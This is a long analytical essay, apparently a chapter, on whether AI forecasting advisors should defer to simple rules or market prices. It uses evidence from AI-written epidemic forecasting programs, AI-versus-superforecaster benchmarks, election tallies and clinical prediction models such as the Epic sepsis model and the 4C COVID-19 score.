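AI systems can now write forecasting models as well as run them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a Google system called ERA (Empirical Research Assistance). A language model writes a program, the system scores it on past data, and the model then rewrites the more promising versions, often hundreds of times. For US COVID-19 hospitalisations in 2024–25, ERA chose programs by their accuracy over the preceding six weeks. The chosen programs had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble (lower is better).

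This 11 percent gain came from a difference in the data. The hub's forecasters had worked with first reports from hospitals, while ERA's programs used the corrected figures available after the season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last known figure was later revised. The two methods were equally good where the figure changed by 1 percent or less, but ERA's score was 31 percent better where it changed by more than a quarter. The flu comparison based on CDC's final figures had a similar flaw.

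*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test that avoided this problem. The team submitted forecasts from a revised system throughout the 2025–26 season. An ensemble of the system's AI-written programs consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), including early in the RSV forecasting effort, when there was little past data. Bracher and Funk add that it ranked first for all three diseases.

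This is strong evidence against deferring to a flat line in seasonal disease forecasting, but it does not show that the best programs must be complex. In the 2025 study, 14 of the strategies ERA tried beat the hub ensemble over a three-week test, though the same data problem may have helped them. Most combined two existing models. The most common components were a seasonal average from past years and a regression on recent values, which a second method then refined. An advisor that can write and test programs could therefore use simple rules as components instead of choosing between them and its own forecast.

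Such a search needs past outcomes to score its programs against. ERA had weekly results from 52 states and territories to learn from, going back to 2020. An advisor has almost no such data in the third week of a new epidemic, or when asked about an election held every four years.

### The keys to the White House

Katsikopoulos and colleagues present a tallying rule for predicting US presidential elections as a success for simple methods. The historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok devised it in 1981 from the elections of 1860 to 1980. It has 13 true-or-false statements, or keys, such as that the sitting president is running again, the economy is not in recession and the administration has had no major scandal. If six or more are false, the rule predicts that the party in the White House will lose.

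In 2016, Lichtman predicted that Donald Trump would win, while most poll-based forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton. Trump won the presidency but lost the popular vote. In 2000, Lichtman had predicted a victory for Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Katsikopoulos and colleagues wrote that the keys had correctly predicted every election since 1984, but this is true only if the 2000 prediction is judged by the popular vote and the 2016 prediction by who became president. In 2024, Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won both the presidency and the popular vote.

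The record from 1984 to 2024 is therefore nine out of eleven by either standard. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time, but they are a weak baseline when some elections are easy to call. If five of the eleven were obvious to everyone, the keys were right on four of the other six, and coin tosses would match or beat that about a third of the time.

Scoring the forecasts as probabilities gives a different picture of 2016. Lichtman names a winner without giving odds, so his predictions count as 100 percent. His Brier score is 0 for 2016 and 1 for 2024, an average of 0.5. Nate Silver's 2016 forecast scored 0.51, and his nearly even odds in 2024 scored 0.25, an average of 0.38. Two elections can't show who is the better forecaster, but the comparison shows how heavily the Brier score penalizes a confident rule when it fails.

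The keys are also less simple than they look. Equal weights keep the variance low, but Lichtman and Keilis-Borok had only 31 past elections to use in choosing 13 keys and a threshold, so their choices may have fitted chance patterns. Several keys also require judgment, such as whether a candidate is charismatic or whether the administration has had a major success abroad, so two people can get different totals for the same election.

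An AI advisor that had deferred to Lichtman's tally in 2024 would have predicted a Harris victory without reservation. Nothing in the tally indicated that this election was different, and because the rule's record looked nearly perfect at the time, deferring to it would have seemed especially safe.

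## Language models forecasting one-off events

Some questions have no time series, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. The recency heuristic has no latest value to repeat, and a complex learned model has hardly any similar past cases to fit. It is also not obvious which simple rule to choose, so one-off events are the hardest test of premise 2, that well-chosen simple rules tend to win under radical uncertainty.

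One result is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average over many different events. They also prefer events that have not happened yet, because answers can leak into tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a language-model system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system beat the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, which they did not do for the crowd. Without recalibration, the system scored 0.0999. Wrongly dated web pages may also have revealed some outcomes.

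### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI forecasts with those of "superforecasters", Tetlock's word for people with unusually good forecasting records. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are dataset questions that a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents amounts to a probability of 36 percent. Metaculus publishes a pooled forecast instead of a price, and ForecastBench treats the two alike. Entrants can see the price or pooled forecast as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due.

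Raw Brier scores can't fairly compare entrants who answered different questions, because some questions are easier than others. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains how ForecastBench's published code corrects for this on market questions. It subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, m is the market price on the day the forecast is due, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an event happens after a forecaster gave it 80 percent and the market 70 percent. The adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, and lower is better. The code averages these scores, adds the market's average squared error C over all questions, and converts the result to a scale called the Brier Index:

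Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50. An entrant's overall score is the mean of its scores on the two kinds of question.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and over 61 for language models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from perfect. A forecaster could get it by giving a probability of 68.9 percent to each event on a list and having all of them happen.

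### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p = 0.41, meaning that if they were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41 percent of the time. The result is compatible with equality but does not prove it, since a small test can easily miss a real difference. The institute had earlier projected parity for May 2027 by extending the trend in a straight line, with a 95 percent interval that began in April 2026, according to its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier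 to Interpret*.

Good Judgment disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. Its main objection is that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The criticism is fair, and the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. However, the human score is based on the median of 39 people's forecasts, so it benefits from pooling, though not from discussion.

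Good Judgment also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. It points out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen, which suggests it may have done little more than copy them.

The institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but it appears to have published no results by early December. The companies that build forecasting systems have an interest in the outcome. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of them, Preseen, has dropped an earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament in August, but compares such results to exhibition matches.

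### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. Good Judgment's objection to an out-of-date human baseline therefore does not apply to it. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the remaining questions, then combined the forecasts within each team, taking the median for yes/no questions. The head-to-head score on a yes/no question is

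100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60 percent and the professionals 80 percent, the score is about −29.

| Round | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
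| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If all the questions had been yes/no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which was not significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the professionals may still have a modest lead, but not the large one they had in 2025. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

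These systems use some simple rules themselves. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is a verbal version of the recency heuristic. Most winning entrants also keep their probabilities between a set minimum and maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. But FutureEval mainly compares bots with people, and testing premise 2 requires comparing them with a simple rule.

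### Repeating the market price

ForecastBench allows such a test because its entrants can see a market price. An advisor could follow the rule "repeat the price" without doing any research. Dominus calculated what this rule would have scored on market questions as of August 2026. The table adds the Brier score corresponding to each index value.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
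|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Repeat the price shown | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The institute runs each baseline language model twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Without the price, the models did little better than a forecaster who always answers 50 percent. Including the price improved 29 of 30 runs, but the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse on average than the price alone.

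Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, which accounts for entries that look good by luck.

The figure of 442 somewhat overstates how many entries did worse than a rule they could have followed. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the entrants saw, but the test uses the adjusted score, which is based on the price ten days later. The later price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084), so even an entrant who copied the price shown would have tended to do worse than the benchmark. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries, or 75 percent, scored no better than they would have by copying the price shown. This simpler count makes no allowance for luck, but it also suggests that most entrants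 would have gained by deferring.

### The two near exceptions

Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only entries to beat the market in a test without the correction for multiple comparisons. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would be expected to finish this far ahead by chance.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. The argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024, before the outcomes were known. It is much weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system in July because it was ahead on market questions, and Dominus's test in August used many of the same outcomes. Any luck that brought the system to the institute's attention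 would also have lowered its p-value.

The superforecasters' advantage rests on only 57 questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. They had also seen the market's prices, so they were adjusting the rule's answer rather than forecasting without it. One wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right.

Good Judgment offers more recent evidence in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*. On the day before the election, its superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in the undecided Alaska race. They would also lead if the Republican won. But a single correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of the lead, because the races were not independent. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas,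 Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four.

By these results, whether an AI advisor should defer to the market price depends on its forecasting record. ForecastBench's baseline models would have been more accurate if they had replaced their answers with the price, as premise 5 requires. But if Cassi's advantage is real, its system would have been less accurate.

Combining a forecast with the market price may improve on the price alone even if the forecaster does worse than the market, just as the hospital's few days of records improved on the regional average when combined with it. But the gain shrinks if the forecast and the price share the same errors, which is likely when the advisor has already seen the price. It is also hard to measure how much a forecaster adds. *Beyond Brier* reports that one statistical measure of added information was too noisy to rank forecasters. Its reliability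 across random halves of the questions was 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

### How simple is a market price?

Repeating a price is simple, but the price pools the research and reasoning of many traders. The hiatus rule similarly drew on managers' experience. Some of the traders now use AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that founders of forecasting companies say their systems make money on prediction markets. A price may therefore contain the forecasts of complex learned models, and its success is poor evidence that using little information works better than using a lot.

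Some AI systems already rely on market prices without an explicit rule telling them to. The *Financial Times* tested one on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and it did about as well as the market. Good Judgment notes that the system cited market-based trackers when explaining its forecasts for two of the meetings. The company adds that superforecasters were 100 percent certain of a cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the cut came. Moving from 92 to 100 percent improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.154 if it does not, so the move improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 96 percent.

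A price is also more trustworthy on some subjects than on others. A study of about one million questions and contracts found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened across 12 domains but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, as EconoTimes reported in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, which means traders consider them nearly settled. The average entrant did best relative to the market on questions with prices closer to 50 percent. One likely reason is that poorly informed forecasters tend to give middling probabilities, which hurt their scores most when traders are rightly confident. The case for an advisor to repeat the market price is therefore strongest when the price is extreme,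 but people also need advice least on those questions.

### Questions without a price

An AI advisor can follow the rule "repeat the price" only if people are betting on the question. In March 2020, Lombardy's officials would almost certainly have found no prediction market on how many intensive-care beds they would need. Traders and tournament organisers need outcomes that anyone can check, preferably within months. The possible answers to such questions are known in advance, so the questions cover a milder form of radical uncertainty and leave out the inventions and upheavals that nobody has thought to ask about.

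AI systems can answer forecasting questions that have no market price, but it is hard to know how good the answers are. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and answered 7 percent. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody can score the forecasts for years.

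Officials also want to know what will happen if they act, for example by imposing a quarantine. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute are now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because they can replay the same game with one decision changed and see the effect.

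Alexander adds that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. Alexander describes this kind of error as a yearly pattern; a single surprise would be only weak evidence against the forecasters. Deferring to the status quo would not have helped, because it would have put the chance even lower.

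## Simple and complex methods in medicine

Doctors make the same kind of prediction about thousands of patients and often learn within weeks whether they were right, so medicine allows much larger tests of simple rules than elections do. Diseases, treatments and patients also change often enough for researchers to see how well prediction methods work under new conditions.

### The coronary-care tree

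Psychologists of the ecological rationality school often cite a case from a 100-bed rural hospital in Michigan. Its doctors had to decide whether patients with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed with monitoring. They could be sued for doing too little but not for doing too much. *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that the doctors sent about 90 percent of these patients to the unit, but only a quarter of the patients in the unit had had a heart attack.

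Researchers offered them a pocket card based on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of cues into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The card listed some 50 probabilities for combinations of seven symptoms, and many doctors disliked it. Green and Mehr tested it in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) by handing out the cards and withdrawing them in alternate weeks. The cards made no difference, because the doctors had changed their behaviour at least six months earlier, after a talk that explained the instrument. The odds of sending a patient to the unit had dropped to about a sixth of their former value, which would lower a starting rate of 90 percent to roughly 60 percent. With or without the card, the doctors performed as well as the instrument at its best.

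Green and Mehr suspected that the doctors had learned which facts mattered and did not need the numbers. They put the facts into a fast-and-frugal tree:

1. If the electrocardiogram shows a certain anomaly (a change in the "ST segment"), send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If it does not, and chest pain is not the main complaint, assign an ordinary bed.
3. If chest pain is the main complaint, send the patient to the unit if any of five other signs is present, such as an earlier heart attack. Otherwise, assign an ordinary bed.

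Wegwarth and her coauthors report that the doctors' original decisions were no better than chance and that the instrument did better. The tree did best, sending the largest share of heart-attack patients to the unit with comparatively few false alarms.

The sample was small, with 89 patients in the trial year. If a quarter of them, about 22 people, had heart attacks, a rule that caught 20 would score nine percentage points higher than one that caught 18. The instrument was also used outside the region where it was developed. Its developers had worked with several thousand patients in New England, while Green and Mehr designed the tree in Michigan. The tree also uses facts that the instrument's developers had already singled out. The case shows that doctors can apply the lessons of a statistical model without doing its arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that the tree predicts better.

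### Machine learning against logistic regression

Larger comparisons are usually between machine learning and logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network but uses much more information than a tree with three questions. The most common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

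In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression from 71 studies. They measured the difference between the methods on a log-odds scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. Machine learning's apparent advantage came from the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, where it led by an average of 0.34. With a lead of that size, machine learning would have an AUC of 0.81 where logistic regression had 0.75.

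The better studies are still consistent with a modest advantage for flexible methods, since a lead of 0.18 would raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The setting also favours simple models, because the median study had 1,250 patients and only eight outcome events per predictor, which would have given a flexible method high variance. The review covers papers from 2016 and 2017, long before hospitals used large pretrained models.

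Newer comparisons on larger datasets have mixed results. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review of models that predict kidney injury, concludes that using few variables and adjusting the model locally do more than a complex architecture to help a model work in another hospital. For example, a random forest with 20 variables worked moderately well in five other Chinese hospitals and improved after researchers refitted it there. In a larger test of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the more complex version performed better.

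### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of all US patients, released a model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had checked it thoroughly.

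Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a check in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, during which the model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alarms in 6,971 stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

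Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

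University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a more basic problem, found in a later study of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62 percent of the time for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model probably relied on tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, so its high score for the whole stay partly reflected the doctors' judgment.

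X-ray models can take similar shortcuts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, weight and other characteristics, whose X-rays had the same scanner type and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52.

The sepsis model was itself a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so its failure doesn't clearly favor simple rules. In 2022, Epic replaced it with gradient-boosted trees, which hospitals could adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82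 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

Epic changed the type of model, the inputs and the local adjustment all at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from complexity. The new model also raises many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flags have sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a single national cut-off score would work badly.

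The AUCs above are for whole encounters, but a doctor sees one score at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately.

Hospitals would probably not have done better with a simple rule. Doctors have long used qSOFA, which counts three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Based on other studies, Wong and colleagues judge that Epic's new model outperforms qSOFA.

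### Single measurements against 22 COVID-19 models

Unlike sepsis, COVID-19 was a new disease, and by May 2020 researchers had published dozens of models for predicting which patients would become severely ill or die. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 of these models on 411 patients admitted to a London hospital between February and April. Of these patients, 180 deteriorated, meaning that they needed help with breathing or died, including 115 who died.

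The team judged each model by whether it beat the best single measurement, which was oxygen saturation for deterioration and age for death. Each of these measurements had an AUC of 0.76, while the models' AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. One of the two best models was NEWS2, a general warning score that British doctors had agreed on years before the pandemic.

AUC does not show whether a model leads to better decisions, so the team also calculated net benefit:

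net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which a doctor would treat. Suppose doctors treat at a risk of 20 percent, so they accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If 28 of 100 patients will die, and a rule flags 22 of them along with 28 patients who will survive, its net benefit is 0.22 − 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.15. Treating everyone gives 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.10. None of the 22 models had a consistently higher net benefit than oxygen saturation or age alone.

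This is good evidence for using a single cue early in an epidemic, but it doesn't show that a single cue beats complex learned models, because thirteen of the 22 models were points scores and the rest were logistic regressions. Several of the worst were very simple. A score based on age, sex and high blood pressure had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting deterioration. Another score, which Chinese researchers had extracted from boosted trees, used three blood measurements and had an AUC of only 0.58 for predicting death, although more than half of the London patients lacked one of the three measurements. Compressing a complex model into a short rule, as Dubova and colleagues suggest, does not help if the original model has learned patterns peculiar to one hospital.

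Each of the new models that Gupta and his coauthors tested was developed with data from a single centre. In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, published a few months later, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) introduced the British 4C Mortality Score, which drew on data from 260 hospitals. They used data from 35,463 patients to narrow 41 candidate predictors to eight, and a doctor can add up the score by hand.

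| Fact on admission | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 50–59: 2; 60–69: 4; 70–79: 6; 80 or over: 7 |
| Sex | Male: 1 |
| Other illnesses | One: 1; two or more: 2 |
| Breaths per minute | 20–29: 1; 30 or more: 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | Below 92 percent: 2 |
| Consciousness | Reduced: 2 |
| Urea in the blood (mmol/L) | 7–14: 1; above 14: 3 |
| C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation (mg/L) | 50–99: 1; 100 or more: 2 |

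An alert man of 72 with diabetes gets 6 points for his age, 1 for his sex, 1 for diabetes and 0 for alertness. He gets 1 more for taking 24 breaths per minute, 2 for an oxygen saturation of 90 percent, 1 for a urea of 8 and 2 for a C-reactive protein of 120, which brings his total to 14. Among the 22,361 later patients used to test the score, 31 percent of those with 9 to 14 points died.

The team also trained gradient-boosted trees with more variables. On the later patients, the trees ranked risk slightly better, with an AUC of 0.779 against 0.767, but had a worse Brier score, at 0.197 against 0.171. That was only a little better than the 0.210 from predicting the average death rate of 30.1 percent for every patient. The team had tuned the trees to classify and rank patients rather than to give accurate probabilities, and a simple correction might have closed the gap. Even so, the result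 suggests that eight facts held nearly all the useful information.

The 4C score is a simple rule to use, but creating it took a great deal of data. Its developers collected training data until 20 May 2020, after the first wave had peaked. An advisor in early March would have had to choose among single measurements, models from a few hospitals in China, and borrowed rules such as NEWS2.

### Calibration drift

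A model is well calibrated if about 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Calibration can get worse while the model's ranking of patients by risk stays almost the same.

Suppose a score gives 600 patients a 5 percent risk of death and 400 patients a 30 percent risk, predicting 150 deaths in total. A new drug then halves the true risk in both groups. The high-risk patients are still six times as likely to die as the others, and the AUC barely changes, from 0.74 to 0.72. But the score now overstates every patient's risk by a factor of two, and only 75 patients die. A hospital that reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 20 percent would still admit the whole high-risk group, even though their true risk is now 15 percent.

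Once the hospital has seen enough recent outcomes, it can correct the error by halving each prediction. After 1,000 patients, it would expect 150 deaths and see about 75, which is clear evidence of the error. After 40 patients, it would expect six deaths and see about three, which could easily be luck.

Van Calster and his coauthors describe a large case of such drift. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated the death rate in Britain and Ireland by more each year. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. Ten years later it predicted 7.6 percent, but only 2.8 percent died, partly because care had improved. Its AUC did not steadily decline over the period.

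Complex models drift too. The same paper describes a study in which researchers trained several kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They used data on patients from 2003 for training and followed the models' accuracy until 2012. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk as injuries became rarer. Some methods can drift more than others, though. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees gave probabilities that were somewhat too extreme.

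The 4C score shows that a simple rule can fail, although it held up well at first. In Britain's second wave, 17 percent of 76,588 patients died, a far smaller share than in the spring, but *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* found no need to recalibrate the score. This is consistent with a covariate shift, in which patients were less ill on admission but the risk at each score stayed much the same.

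By 2022, a given 4C score no longer corresponded to the same risk of death. Maze, Williman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, studied 2,319 admissions in New Zealand during the Omicron wave, when nearly four in five patients had had at least two vaccine doses. The 4C score predicted that 15.5 percent would die, but 6.3 percent did. CURB-65, an older pneumonia score, predicted 4.5 percent. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* found that in Colombia, 4C overestimated the risk of patients with medium and high scores and was especially poorly calibrated after doctors began to use corticosteroids.

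The 4C score still ranked the New Zealand patients very well by risk of death, with an AUC of 0.87, but the same score now corresponded to a lower risk. In Britain in 2020, only patients who scored 3 or less, 7 percent of the total, had a risk of death near 1 percent. In New Zealand, the risk was that low for everyone who scored below 8, or 55 percent of patients. An advisor that deferred to the original thresholds would have kept many people in hospital who could have gone home.

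A useful model can cause its own drift. If doctors treat the patients it flags and more of them survive, the model will seem to overestimate their risk. Hospitals can't tell from death rates alone whether such a model has become inaccurate or is helping doctors save lives.

### The case for scale

Pretrained models of health records are the most direct medical test of premise 3, that larger scale does not remove the advantage of simple rules. Developers train such a model on the diagnoses, prescriptions and tests in a huge number of patient records, then fit a small predictor on top of it for each task.

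In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on the records of up to 1.8 million patients at Stanford Medicine. They used data from a few years, such as 2009 to 2012, and tested how well the models predicted deaths in hospital, long stays, readmissions and transfers to intensive care in later years. On tasks where accuracy declined, the AUC of a transformer, the best-known type of model, fell by an average of 3 percent after five to nine years, compared with 7 percent for a logistic regression on counts of the same medical codes. More pretraining data made the models more robust.

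This is evidence that scale helps with the gradual changes that ordinarily occur in hospitals. It is less relevant to whether AI advisors should defer to simple rules, because the comparison model was a regression with a very large number of inputs. A short score like 4C might have had a smaller decline in performance than either model.

The following year, in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records*, the team took a model pretrained at Stanford and tested it on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and a hospital in Boston. It matched boosted trees trained on all the local data, and it was 13 percent better when few local examples were available. Simple heuristics should have an advantage when data are scarce because their variance is low, but a model pretrained on the records of millions of other patients can also have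 low variance. Pretraining helps only to the extent that the new patients resemble the earlier ones.

Language models also bring knowledge from medical texts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests one step at a time. Its most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 20 percent for experienced doctors. The doctors worked without the colleagues, reference books and search engines they would normally use for such cases. The team kept the newest cases apart to check whether the system had memorised published answers, but the diseases in those cases were already known.

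*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a test of a language model in ordinary care, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant that used the model to check their decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study. The result is still impressive because the developers had not trained the model on these clinics' past patients, as a conventional prediction model would have required.

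Members of the public gained much less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary facts from users. But even an accurate model may not help people who leave out important symptoms or misunderstand its answer.

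None of these three studies compared the language model with a simple rule, and none involved a disease that was missing from the medical literature. A closer test of premise 3 would give a model only what doctors knew in March 2020 and ask it to rank the London patients by risk. To justify its complexity, the model would have to rank them more accurately than their age and oxygen saturation do.

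## Simple and complex methods in finance

Investors have long records of prices to learn from, but past prices are a poor guide to future returns. When a profitable pattern becomes known, investors trade on it until it weakens or disappears. Finance is therefore a good test of how well complex learned models work when data is plentiful but contains very little useful information.

### How optimisation magnifies errors

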